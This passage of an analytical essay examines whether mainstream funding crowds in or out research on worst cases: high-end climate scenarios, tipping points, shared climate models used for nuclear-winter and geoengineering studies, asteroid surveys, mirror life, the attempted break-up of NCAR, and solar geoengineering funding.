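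*Climate Endgame* called for that work. It defined extreme climate change as warming of 3 °C or more by 2100, because this is well beyond the agreed targets, the IPCC already rates every one of its main categories of concern as high or very high risk between 2 and 3 °C, and both self-amplifying changes and uncertainty about the impacts grow from there. But most of the research it proposed was about things other than temperature, such as a cyclone that destroys a region's power lines shortly before a deadly heatwave, or several major farming regions failing in the same year. It cited an estimate that the yearly chance of large maize losses across the four main producing regions rises from 7 per cent at 2 °C to 86 per cent at 4 °C. Scientists had made such estimates for single crops, but according to Kemp and colleagues, the closest attempts to work out how climate change could cause a global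 catastrophe were popular science books.

### The scenario that everybody used

Critics of these studies say that counting mentions of temperatures misses most research on high warming, because scientists usually refer to high warming by the name of a scenario. The most important of these scenarios is RCP8.5, a "representative concentration pathway" in which greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. In 2013, the IPCC's best estimate was that this would cause about 4.3 °C of warming by the last two decades of the century. A search for "4 °C" might find none of the charts in a chapter that shows crops, fisheries and coastlines under RCP8.5.

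Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, searched Google Scholar and found more than 8,500 papers from January 2020 to mid-June 2021 that used RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5. Almost 7,200 of them used RCP8.5. The count probably includes some papers that only mention a scenario, but even half as many would be a great deal of research on a world more than 4 °C warmer.

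Few of these scientists were looking for the worst case. Pielke and Ritchie trace the choice of RCP8.5 to two technical reasons. It resembled the highest scenarios in earlier assessments, so modellers could compare their results with older ones. It also produced a strong signal, because the effect of greenhouse gases stands out more clearly from natural year-to-year variation when concentrations are high. Van Vuuren and colleagues note that modellers need more repeated runs to tell two low-emission scenarios apart. High warming therefore took less computer time to study. This looks like an accidental case of crowding in, since a large mainstream modelling programme produced thousands of studies of high-end warming because high-emission scenarios suited the models.

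The literature did study a very hot world, but often as the expected future instead of a tail risk. Detlef van Vuuren, who has helped design scenarios for many years, told McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, that RCP8.5 was always a low-probability, high-risk scenario. Its designers placed it at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. Many researchers nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", meaning the likely result of doing nothing. Pielke and Ritchie say that the IPCC did so too, and call the continued use of such scenarios a failure of scientific integrity. In RCP8.5, the world burns about six times as much coal per person by 2100, while energy forecasters expected coal use to peak soon if it had not already.

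The dispute reached a journal in October 2022, when Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied to *Climate Endgame* in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that scientists should study catastrophe but did not think scientists were neglecting it. RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 made up about half of scenario mentions in the IPCC's last two volumes on impacts. They thought a more realistic high-emission path would lead to between 2.1 and 3.5 °C of warming, with damage of perhaps 2 to 15 per cent of world income in 2100, in a world still much richer than today's. They also pointed to the harm exaggerated fears have done, such as the forced sterilisation programmes that followed predictions of overpopulation. They warned that more emphasis on the worst cases risked "crowding out a needed focus on more plausible futures".

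In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that a count of scenarios measures the wrong thing. A scenario specifies only human emissions. The resulting temperature could be much higher or lower, and the effect on societies depends on a lot besides temperature. Even if emissions stay well below RCP8.5, warming could reach the same level if the Earth responds more strongly than expected or if emissions continue for longer. A smaller amount of warming could also be catastrophic for a fragile society.

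They illustrated this with a calculation. Suppose that emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and people's reactions each have a 99 per cent chance of turning out non-catastrophic, independently of one another. The chance that at least one is catastrophic is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. This is not a reliable estimate, because the 99 per cent is only an assumption and the calculation treats a disaster at any one stage as a disaster overall, though a society may be able to absorb a bad result at one of them. But the main point doesn't depend on the figure. We can learn little from thousands of papers on crop yields under RCP8.5 about whether a famine in three regions at once would bring down governments.

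### What the counts can support

The two sides counted different things, and both counts can be right, because an IPCC author may refer to 1.5 °C throughout a discussion of policy and to RCP8.5 throughout the charts of impacts. When an anonymous critic raised the objection on the forum where Jehn had posted the 2022 paper, Jehn replied that mentions of RCP8.5 had risen by about 10 per cent between the fifth and sixth assessments, a much smaller change than in mentions of temperatures. Another reader suggested checking how many mentions of low temperatures came next to words like "Paris Agreement", to separate discussion of the target from research on impacts. That would be a good test, because if most of them did, the falling share would mainly reflect a change in what the reports discuss.

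In the same exchange, Jehn agreed that extreme warming was unlikely and said the research gap was more between 2 and 3.5 °C. This fits both counts well. Researchers focused on 1.5 and 2 °C because of the targets, and on 4 °C and above because they needed a strong signal. That left less work on about 3 °C, one of the more likely outcomes.

The share of the IPCC's discussion devoted to high-end warming has very probably fallen since the fourth assessment. It is much less clear that its share of research on impacts has fallen. Nothing in these studies suggests that the total amount of research on high-end warming has declined, and the thousands of papers on RCP8.5 suggest a lot of activity. The best evidence of neglect concerns which topics get studied. It is a weaker kind of evidence, because it rests mostly on the judgement of Kemp and colleagues that hardly anyone had studied how societies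 might fail, though their opponents did not cite a body of such research in reply.

No one in this debate measured funding. Finding out whether the Paris target brought new people to questions about 1.5 °C or moved them from work on high warming would take data on individual researchers or grants before and after 2015. Competition is certain only for computer time. A modelling centre that runs an additional low scenario has less time for a high one, and vice versa, so Burgess and colleagues could be right that worst-case work sometimes displaces other research.

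### The new scenarios of 2026

In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design of the scenarios for the next round, CMIP7. They judged emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 to be implausible, because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the growth of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. The new list has seven scenarios, and its highest, called simply High, has emissions "as high as plausible" in a world that rolls back its existing climate policies. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model:

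| Highest common scenario | IPCC assessment | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| A1FI | Third and fourth | 4.6 °C (3.5–6.1) |
| RCP8.5 | Fifth | 4.9 °C (3.7–6.5) |
| SSP5-8.5 | Sixth | 4.6 °C (3.5–6.2) |
| High | Seventh | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |

Total carbon dioxide emissions from 2024 to 2100 are about half as large in the High scenario as in SSP5-8.5. Hausfather estimates that a world with today's policies would end the century about 1.7 °C cooler than under SSP5-8.5, and that progress in cutting emissions probably accounts for about 0.7 °C of this. The rest of the difference exists because SSP5-8.5, the old worst case, was never very likely. Mainstream climate funding has therefore helped make that worst case less likely, and in doing so has removed it from the scenarios modellers study by default.

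The *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* from the World Climate Research Programme, which runs CMIP, states that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 under the new high scenario. Hausfather puts the chance at about 60 per cent by 2150, and the chance of 5 °C at about 20 per cent. Even in the Medium scenario, in which governments keep their 2025 policies, the chance of 4 °C is about 3 per cent by 2100 and 25 per cent by 2150.

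These numbers change how scientists have to study the climate's worst cases. Under RCP8.5, they could get a 4 °C world from the middle of the results. Now they have to look at the upper end, where the climate is unusually sensitive, or at the years after 2100. The design of CMIP7 helps with both. Where their models allow it, centres will enter emissions and have the model calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air, so the results will include the risk that forests and soils absorb less of it as the world warms. Earlier rounds prescribed the concentration, which left that risk out. Centres will also run every scenario to at least 2150, and ideally at least two of them to 2500. Since the Medium and High scenarios reach 2.9 and 3.3 °C in 2100, the neglected range around 3 °C should also get more attention.

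Other choices in the design work against the study of worst cases. Van Vuuren and colleagues suggest that centres with time for extra runs could give priority to the three low scenarios, where the signal is hardest to detect. The scenarios also leave out any effect of climate change on the economy, farming or energy use. This is sensible because impact researchers add those effects later and would otherwise count them twice, but in the High scenario people go on producing and emitting as if the warming did them no harm. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption matters most at high levels of warming. Separate studies are needed to cover how climate damage to a society feeds back into its economy and policies, which is central to *Climate Endgame*.

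Scenario designers and the people who use their work also face political pressure. On 16 May 2026, US President Donald Trump posted "good riddance" to RCP8.5 and wrote that a UN committee had admitted it was wrong. McSweeney and colleagues explain that the IPCC had made no such statement and does not create or retire scenarios. A year earlier, a White House order had listed government agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. Some of the criticism is fair, since agencies and researchers did present an unlikely case as a likely one. But such attacks may also add to the fear of seeming alarmist that Jehn and colleagues described, and make scientists more reluctant to work on extreme cases even when they label them properly.

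### A chapter on tipping points

The IPCC's seventh assessment, now in preparation, will give more room to one kind of worst case. Its physical science volume will have a chapter on abrupt changes, unlikely but damaging events, and tipping points. The IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group I Contribution* defines a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. The collapse of an ice sheet or the death of a rainforest might be examples.

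Governments argued about this chapter when they approved the outline in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025. According to *IPCC Approves Working Group Report Outlines* (Bose 2025), India and Saudi Arabia objected to the term "tipping points" as colloquial and wanted to replace it with "high-impact, low-probability events". Italy, Vanuatu, Senegal, Jamaica and several other countries defended the term. The two scientists who lead the working group, from France and China, insisted on keeping the topic because there was already a large literature on it. The countries kept the term but put it after a more technical phrase, "critical thresholds", and added the definition in a footnote. India and Saudi Arabia also got the word "storylines" removed, which refers to detailed descriptions of one possible chain of events without a probability.

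The working group leaders' argument suggests that worst-case research can influence the mainstream, since scientists had written enough about tipping points, before any chapter existed, to make it hard for governments to leave the subject out. *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), the report of a joint WCRP and IPCC workshop in Paris in November 2025, notes that IPCC authors have written about abrupt change and "surprises" since the first assessment, and that the sixth covered tipping behaviour across many chapters. Its editors attribute the new chapter to the growth of the science, public interest and concern among decision makers. So pressure from policymakers, which pulled attention towards 1.5 °C after the Paris Agreement, also helped research on tipping points gain a place in the assessment.

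The outline may in turn lead scientists to do new research. At the same meeting, Saudi Arabia complained that scientists would have too little time to respond to the outline. The fifth assessment allowed 4.3 years between the meeting that drafted the outline and the deadline for new literature, and the sixth allowed 4.2, but the plan for the seventh allowed just over three. India said that some of the agreed chapters would need literature that did not yet exist. Both countries had other reasons to want a slower timetable, but their complaint only makes sense if researchers write papers to fit the chapters.

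The workshop brought together people writing the new chapter and other specialists just before the first meeting of all the assessment's authors. They proposed dropping the phrase "low-likelihood" from the IPCC's vocabulary for such events, because readers took it to mean that scientists had estimated the probability and found it small, when in many cases nobody knows the probability. They also recommended studying how a physical collapse would spread through food supplies, economies and governments, which comes close to what Kemp and colleagues had asked for. They found storylines useful for this, though governments had removed the word from the outline nine months earlier.

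According to the workshop report, the most complete climate models do not represent ice sheets and their interaction with ocean currents, and they represent the sudden thawing of frozen ground poorly or not at all. The instruments that monitor the main Atlantic current date back only to the 2000s, so it is hard to tell a long-term decline from natural variation. Until modellers add these processes and have longer records to check them against, they cannot use hotter scenarios to work out when an ice sheet or an ocean current might tip.

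## Shared models, instruments and expertise

Adding a realistic ice sheet to a climate model takes programmers and physicists years, and the work is only useful if the rest of the model already exists. No group that studies only ice-sheet collapse could pay for all of that, but it can use a model that someone else built to forecast ordinary warming. This kind of sharing is probably the strongest way mainstream money increases worst-case research. The earlier model of budgets and wages leaves out this effect because no money reaches the worst-case researchers.

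Suppose a climate model costs $100 million to build and $500,000 to use for one study, and foundations offer $10 million for worst-case studies. The researchers can't afford to build the model themselves, so they do no studies. If a mainstream agency has already built it and lets them use it for free, the same $10 million pays for 20 studies. If the funding boom that paid for the model also raises the cost of each study by 25%, they can still do 16. The spillover share in this example is zero.

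Economists call a good *non-rival* if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, as with computer code and stored data. Computer time, telescope time, an expert's working hours and the chips that AI safety researchers need are all rival, so anyone who borrows them has to compete with the mainstream for them.

### A climate model for everyone

The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado, exists largely to provide shared equipment. American universities awarded only about ten PhDs in meteorology a year in the mid-1950s, according to Physics Today's *What the National Center for Atmospheric Research means to the atmospheric sciences* (2026). A committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that more small grants would not fix this. In 1960 the National Science Foundation (NSF) hired a consortium of universities, the University Corporation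 for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), to run a national centre. NCAR would compete with universities for the same scientists and federal money, so its founders designed it mainly to serve them, by doing work that a single university would struggle to do alone.

Climate models were one example. In the early decades, computers changed so quickly that institutions had to rewrite their models every three to five years. NCAR rewrote its model and gave away the code and manuals, so a university department could test an idea without hiring a software engineer. The current version, the Community Earth System Model (CESM), links models of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. The US Department of Energy also used CESM's architecture to build a climate model for its own supercomputers.

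A small team of outsiders can use CESM to study a worst case. In 2024 René van Westen, Michael Kliphuis and Henk Dijkstra of Utrecht University published an experiment on the main Atlantic current, which carries heat towards Europe. They ran an older version of CESM for about 2,200 simulated years on the Dutch national supercomputer, very slowly adding fresh water to the North Atlantic. The current collapsed after roughly 1,750 years, and some European cities then cooled by 5 to 15 °C. The experiment needed far more fresh water than Greenland's ice now releases, so it can't be used to predict when a real collapse would happen. But it did show that a collapse can happen in a complex climate model, which had been in doubt.

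Research on solar geoengineering has relied on CESM even more heavily. This counts as worst-case research in part because many supporters of geoengineering see it as an emergency measure against extreme warming, and because suddenly stopping it could bring very rapid warming. In 2018 Simone Tilmes of NCAR and her colleagues described 20 simulations of adding sulphur dioxide to the upper atmosphere at four latitudes, with the amounts adjusted each year to keep temperatures near their 2020 level. The team published the output, so other scientists could study the effects on rainfall or crops without running the model themselves.

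Those simulations used a version of CESM called the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model (WACCM), which extends to about 140 kilometres above the ground and calculates the chemistry of the ozone layer. Scientists built it to study the upper atmosphere in general. The first simulations took their background warming from RCP8.5, the scenario that climate modellers favoured for its strong signal. A later set, published in 2022, used a middle scenario. In both cases the geoengineering researchers took the model and the scenario from mainstream climate research.

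### Nuclear winter

The same model has become central to research on nuclear winter. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) dates the revival of this research to 2007, after nearly two decades in which many scientists and policymakers had turned to other subjects. The 2007 studies used a NASA climate model. In a simulated war between India and Pakistan, fires put 5 million tonnes of black smoke into the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where it can stay for years. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) describes the resulting climate change as unprecedented in recorded human history. A war between the United States and Russia could put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere.

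In 2014 Michael Mills of NCAR and his colleagues ran the smaller case on WACCM. Surface temperatures stayed lower for more than 25 years, and populated areas lost 20 to 50 per cent of their ozone. The team could calculate the ozone loss because the chemistry was already in the model. In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues ran the 150-million-tonne case on both WACCM and the NASA model. In both models, summer temperatures fell below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

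The famine estimates also rely on borrowed tools. Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues fed the results for 5 million tonnes of smoke into several crop models, and world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans in the models fell by about 12 per cent in the first year. Robock and colleagues say that famine could threaten 1 to 2 billion people after a smaller war and most of the world's population after the largest. Their map of the largest war assumes that international trade stops, which strongly affects the result. It also leaves out fallout and the loss of fertiliser, transport and workers.

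Robock and colleagues write that no key US federal agency now funds research on these effects. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for much of the recent work. Its grants would not have covered a new climate model, so most of these studies would probably not exist without the models from NCAR and NASA.

Scientists at the US weapons laboratories have also used NCAR's models and reached less alarming conclusions. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the same war between India and Pakistan. When they started CESM with 5 million tonnes of smoke high in the atmosphere, they found cooling similar to that in earlier studies. They then used Los Alamos's own fire model, developed largely for wildfires, to simulate where the smoke would go. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes, but most of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain soon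 washes it out, and the climate changed much less. Alan Robock and two colleagues objected that the simulated city had too little to burn and that the simulation covered only 40 minutes of the fire.

In 2020 Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, the other main weapons laboratory, used NCAR's weather model for the smoke plumes and the Energy Department's climate model for the rest. They found that the effect on climate depended on the amount of fuel. Robock and colleagues list this paper among those that agree with their results for a comparable amount of smoke high in the atmosphere. The two sides therefore largely agree on what the smoke would do once it got there, which the shared models cover. They disagree about whether burning cities would send it that high, which the climate models were not built to answer.

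Ross attributes the dispute mainly to institutional interests. Severe climate effects would make a first strike self-defeating, and the laboratories that design the weapons benefit from a policy that keeps a first strike possible. He also accuses the laboratories, which have much more money than the universities, of working apart from civilian scientists. These incentives are real, but they don't determine how high the smoke would rise, and Ross accepts that many of the uncertainties are genuine.

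At the request of Congress, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published an independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in June 2025. The review set out the chain of causes from the choice of targets to the collapse of food supplies and found that uncertainty builds up at each step. It ran no simulations of its own and did not predict the effects of any particular war. It also proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads.

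The gaps it found show the limits of borrowing tools funded for other purposes, even when the tools serve those purposes well. Researchers know much less about what would burn in cities than about what burns in forests and on open land. Ecologists have plenty of models of gradual warming but few of sudden cooling, and they can't simply reverse the warming results, because plants, animals and people would have little time to adapt. Estimates of how the oceans would respond rely on a single Earth system model. Many models also treat smoke particles too simply.

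Neither climate nor defense funding is aimed at the fires that would follow a nuclear attack. Climate agencies have little reason to model a bombed city. The US Department of Defense models nuclear explosions, but according to an earlier National Academies report quoted by Robock and colleagues, its assessments cover only prompt military effects, mainly blast and some fallout. Researchers studying the worst case can borrow a model of the atmosphere from climate science and a model of the explosion from defense, but neither field has a good model of the fires that link the two.

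The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, paid for the National Academies review. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the message at the review's launch was to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". This is partly fair, because many older studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of warheads, which no longer match the world's arsenals, and the committee thought that countries would more likely use about half of their weapons than all of them. But the fires and smoke are still so uncertain that a severe nuclear winter remains a possible outcome.

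The main recommendation was to set up model comparison projects like CMIP, a method borrowed from mainstream climate science, to reduce dependence on one model. These projects would also need money. A United Nations panel is preparing its own study for 2027, the first in over 35 years.

### Asteroids and a general-purpose telescope

Astronomers can search for dangerous asteroids in the same images that other astronomers use to study galaxies. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find, by 2020, 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres across, which are large enough to devastate a region. Astronomers have still found fewer than half of the estimated 25,000 objects of that size. NASA pays for dedicated searches, mainly the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona and Pan-STARRS in Hawaii. The world's searches find about 3,000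 near-Earth objects of all sizes a year, and the number known passed 40,000 in late 2025.

NSF and the Department of Energy paid for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, mainly to study dark matter, dark energy, the Milky Way, the solar system and anything in the sky that changes. Its camera photographs the whole visible southern sky every few nights, usually capturing each area twice in a night so that software can look for points of light that have moved. When the observatory released its first images in June 2025, about ten hours of observation had revealed 2,104 new asteroids, seven of them near-Earth objects. Researchers at the University of Washington led a forecast that it would detect about 127,000 near-Earth objects in ten years, including more than 70 per cent of the potentially hazardous ones over 140 metres.

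That would be about four times the yearly rate of all the searches now running, for little more than the cost of software and some influence over the telescope's schedule. This is partly the result of planning. The designers included the solar system among the telescope's main goals from early on, so asteroid researchers had a say in how it would work. Worst-case researchers who arrive after the design is finished, as the nuclear-winter groups did with climate models, have to work with the existing design.

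Rubin has reduced the work left for the dedicated asteroid-detection programme, but the programme is still needed. Rubin mostly points away from the Sun, and the object that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, injuring about 1,500 people, came from the Sun's direction. In visible light, a large dark asteroid can also look the same as a small pale one, so astronomers can only guess its size. NASA is therefore building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope solely for finding asteroids, at a cost of more than $1 billion. It detects their heat and can look closer to the Sun.

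### The biologists who warned about mirror life

In synthetic biology, which builds or redesigns biological systems, worst-case research drew on researchers from mainstream work. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists make some mirror-image molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make drugs last longer. Some synthetic biologists hoped to build a whole mirror-image bacterium.

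In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working on a mirror cell but stopped after studying the risks. John Glass, whose institute had built a bacterium with a minimal set of genes, and Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who studies the origin of life, also took part, as did immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists.

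The scientists argued that because immune systems largely recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules, human defences would probably miss many features of a mirror bacterium. The enzymes that cut up ordinary proteins could not cut its proteins. Plants and animals might be equally exposed. The viruses that kill bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat them, would also struggle, so a mirror bacterium might spread through soil and water with little to stop it. Most food has the wrong handedness for it, but the scientists said it would not necessarily starve, because some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and engineers could give it the ability to use ordinary sugars. They thought that nobody could build one for at least ten years. They recommended that nobody try and that funders refuse to pay for it, but they supported research on mirror-image molecules for drugs.

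An outsider could have guessed that a mirror bacterium would be dangerous, but judging whether and how soon anyone could build one required people who had built parts of cells. Mainstream funding had trained these people over decades for other purposes, and the analysis took little of their time. The same funding also brought mirror life closer, so it is partly responsible for the danger they described.

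Experts may be less willing to warn when they have more to lose. When experts warned about mirror cells, building one was still at least a decade away, and few companies or careers depended on it. Specialists still disagree about how close research should be allowed to come to a living mirror cell, including whether anyone should build a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins.

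### What would go if NCAR were broken up

Since December 2025 the US government has been trying to break up NCAR, which offers a rare chance to see what happens to worst-case research when shared equipment is at risk. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced the plan and called NCAR a source of "climate alarmism". He said other institutions would take over vital activities such as weather research. In a public letter in January 2026, NSF said it was looking for a new operator for NCAR's supercomputing centre in Wyoming and planned to give up its two research aircraft. It also invited offers for NCAR's headquarters and wanted NCAR's modelling to concentrate on seasonal weather, severe storms and space weather (the effects of solar activity on Earth).

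Court documents show more of the reasoning. *Documents Show Real Reason Why the White House Wants to Break Up NCAR* (Martinez, 2026) quotes a November 2025 budget office memo that proposed refocusing NCAR "on weather and not on climate modeling". Martinez works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the plan, but the quotations come from government files. Another document singled out atmospheric chemistry because it "informs regulations on emissions that the Administration does not support".

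Atmospheric chemistry also makes WACCM useful for research on nuclear winter and solar geoengineering. The reasons Martinez quotes concern neither subject, but research on both would lose the scientists who maintain and improve its main model. Keeping the weather work would not fully protect related tools, because NCAR's model of storms, wildfires and smoke is closely tied to its chemistry research, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. Research on extreme solar storms, which could cause long power cuts, would do better because the government wants to keep space weather work. Both kinds of worst-case research now share one institution, and the difference in how they fare would have little to do with how dangerous each worst case is.

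Studies of high-end warming could suffer too. NCAR is one of four American groups that usually run the common CMIP scenarios. *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling* (Harvey, 2026) reported in March that NCAR's part in the next round was uncertain. In the last round, American groups contributed about 1 petabyte of data and gained access to about 15. The other American groups can't easily replace NCAR's contribution. In 2025, more than 2,000 people left the agency that runs one of them.

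Lawsuits have so far stopped the largest step in the break-up of NCAR, the transfer of its supercomputing centre. UCAR sued four federal bodies on 16 March 2026, alleging that they were punishing Colorado, partly because the state had prosecuted a county official who tried to overturn the 2020 election, as Eos reported. In a later court filing, UCAR (2026) said that NSF had named the supercomputing centre as its first target for transfer. On 1 June Judge Richard Brooke Jackson temporarily blocked the transfer, finding that NSF had given no reason for its decision and had made it before its own deadline for public comments (Zhang 2026, *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer*). The order covers only the supercomputing centre. Colorado has also sued, and the Environmental Defense Fund filed a third case in August (Inside Climate News, *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top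 Federal Climate Research Center*). The courts had not yet decided whether the break-up is legal. NCAR was still operating, and UCAR was still managing it on 21 October (Merket 2026, *UCAR and NSF NCAR researchers honored by AMS and AGU*).

Some of the damage came before any transfer. Zhang reports that UCAR had lost 24 employees, eight of whom worked directly with the supercomputer, and was struggling to recruit. This doesn't measure the effect on worst-case research, and no one has counted the cancelled or postponed studies. But it suggests that expertise is the most fragile of the shared resources. NCAR's code is public, and copies of CESM would survive on computers around the world. A nuclear-winter group could go on running the present version for years, as the Utrecht researchers did with an old one. But improving the ocean, smoke and chemistry calculations, as the National Academies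 want, would take the kind of specialists who have started to leave.

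## Worst-case research kept out of the mainstream

In the 2010s, scientists who wanted to study solar geoengineering already had the main tool, NCAR's free climate model. Finding a funder was harder, because many climate scientists and campaigners thought nobody should study the subject. The leaders of a large programme may keep a worst-case question out because they consider it disreputable, fear it will reduce public support for the programme, or expect it to distract people from the main work.

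In the model of budgets and wages, worst-case research can grow along with the mainstream if enough of the mainstream money spills over, but none does if the programme refuses to fund the topic, however large its budget becomes. Researchers on that topic then rely entirely on independent donors, and a mainstream boom only makes them more expensive to hire. In the earlier example, where pay rises by a quarter as the mainstream budget doubles, the same donations support a fifth fewer people. Donors may not find even that many, since young scientists may turn down well-paid jobs on a topic that senior colleagues despise.

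An excluded topic can also grow quickly once opinions change, even if the research has not become cheaper, and its first funding is likely to come from outside the field. But scientists refuse to fund bad ideas too, and outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a refusal was based on merit or fear.

### Who pays for solar geoengineering

Jessica Wan, a climate scientist, told O'Callaghan (2026) in *'It's extremely controversial'* that geoengineering has been "pretty taboo for a long time". Hundreds of researchers have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which calls on governments to stop funding research on solar geoengineering. *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?*, an analysis by the non-profit SRM360, reports that funders had provided $267 million in total by the end of 2025. Of this, $214 million came in 2021–2025, compared with $19.1 million in 2011–2015. The recent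 average, about $44 million a year after adjusting for inflation, is about 0.002 per cent of the $2 trillion that went into clean energy in 2025.

| Source | Funding through 2025 | Share | Known commitments from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $102 million | 38% | $101 million |
| Governments | $87.5 million | 33% | about $53 million |
| Companies | $77.5 million | 29% | none |

Nearly all of the company money, $75 million, went to one start-up, Stardust Solutions. Without it, funding in 2021–2025 would still have been about seven times as high as a decade earlier. Only about half of the $267 million paid for research, mostly at universities. Another fifth went to non-profits that campaign or inform the public.

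Critics of the technology count its funding differently. *Who Funds and Who Pays*, a study by Sanborn and Sapinski for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which wants the funding to end, found more than $128 million in 2020–2025. Sanborn and Sapinski could put a value on fewer than half of the payments they found, and think the real total is at least three to four times higher. Their figure for 2025 seems too low to include the $60 million that Stardust raised that year. Both counts show the same steep rise.

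The national science academies of Britain and the United States recommended much more spending on solar geoengineering research, but governments mostly declined to fund it while climate budgets as a whole were growing. In 2009 the Royal Society recommended £100 million of research in the United Kingdom alone. The British government funded three projects, which ended in 2014. Across all countries, public funding surged in 2012 and had fallen almost to zero by 2017, according to SRM360's *SRM Funding Overview*. *How Negative Frames Can Undermine Public Support for Studying Solar Geoengineering* reports that the US National Academies recommended $200 million over five years in 2021. The US government has spent or committed $26.5 million in total.

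The best-known experiment was abandoned even though foundations and individual donors had funded it. In 2015 Harvard scientists began planning the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), which would have released a small amount of chalk from a high-altitude balloon to see how the particles spread and reflected light. In 2021 the team postponed a test flight over Sweden after Indigenous groups and environmental organisations objected, and in 2024 it gave up the project. Poulin, in *Experiments, Entrepreneurship, and Community Pushback*, also describes a University of Washington experiment that sprayed salt particles from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. The city council learned of it from a newspaper and voted unanimously to stop it.

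The organisers' conduct was partly to blame. One reply in Issues in Science and Technology's *Solar Climate Intervention* criticised the Harvard team for preparing its flight without first consulting the Saami people of northern Sweden. But the objectors feared that a harmless test would make large-scale use more likely; they were not worried about the chalk itself.

### Why the money came from outside

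Foundations answer to far fewer people than governments do, so they can fund an unpopular subject more easily. Three of them, the Simons Foundation, the Quadrature Climate Foundation and Coefficient Giving, provided just over half of the philanthropic money. More than half of the 33 foundations and investment firms that Sanborn and Sapinski identified owe their wealth to technology. Sanborn and Sapinski suspect that these donors want to protect their industries from rapid cuts in energy use. Whatever the motive, the wealth behind these grants came largely from booms outside climate policy, so climate funding itself could not crowd in worst-case research by this route.

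The new public money comes mostly from one British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The government created it to support risky research and lets it choose its programmes without ministers' approval. Its Exploring Climate Cooling programme has £56.8 million for 22 projects on subjects from volcanic particles to ethics. Symes (2026), in *Exploring Climate Cooling*, defends the programme by arguing that, without public evidence, someone might use these methods without proper scrutiny. ARIA has learned from SCoPEx and requires the team behind any outdoor experiment in the UK to consult local people, publish an independent environmental and legal assessment, and win the approval of an oversight committee and ARIA's chief executive. As of April 2026, no team had confirmed a site.

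Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that the company's investors expect a profit and that it hopes to sell its reflective particles to governments. The investors are therefore betting on deployment, the taboo outcome. Critics complain that Stardust is secretive, and excluding this research from the mainstream may have made that worse. When universities can't test particles outdoors, they leave the subject to people who don't need a university's permission or a public grant. Sanborn and Sapinski found that two-thirds of research grants pay for computer modelling. Discouraging experiments therefore seems to have shifted the work towards modelling and private development, as well as changing how much is done.

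Attitudes have changed quickly. In October 2026, just after the United Nations acknowledged that the world would miss the 1.5 °C target, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Joshua Elliott, whose programme at the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy organised the summit, told Heatmap that Donald Trump's second election was "such a nail in the coffin" (*Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). The topic gained ground when mainstream climate efforts looked likely to fail, rather than when they had money to spare.

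Elliott and his colleagues expect foundations to take the first risk and governments to follow. Martin, Elliott and van Osdol (2026), in *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026*, estimate that extreme climate risks receive less than 0.1 per cent of climate philanthropy. This looks slightly low, because SRM360 counted more than $20 million from foundations for solar geoengineering alone in 2024, about 0.13 per cent of the roughly $15 billion that philanthropy gave to cutting emissions that year. Martin, Elliott and van Osdol also report that funders of work on catastrophic climate risk often can't find enough good projects. Years of exclusion could have caused this shortage, because few people train for a subject with so little funding. If so, the field will grow slowly even after opinions change.

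### Whether it counts as worst-case research

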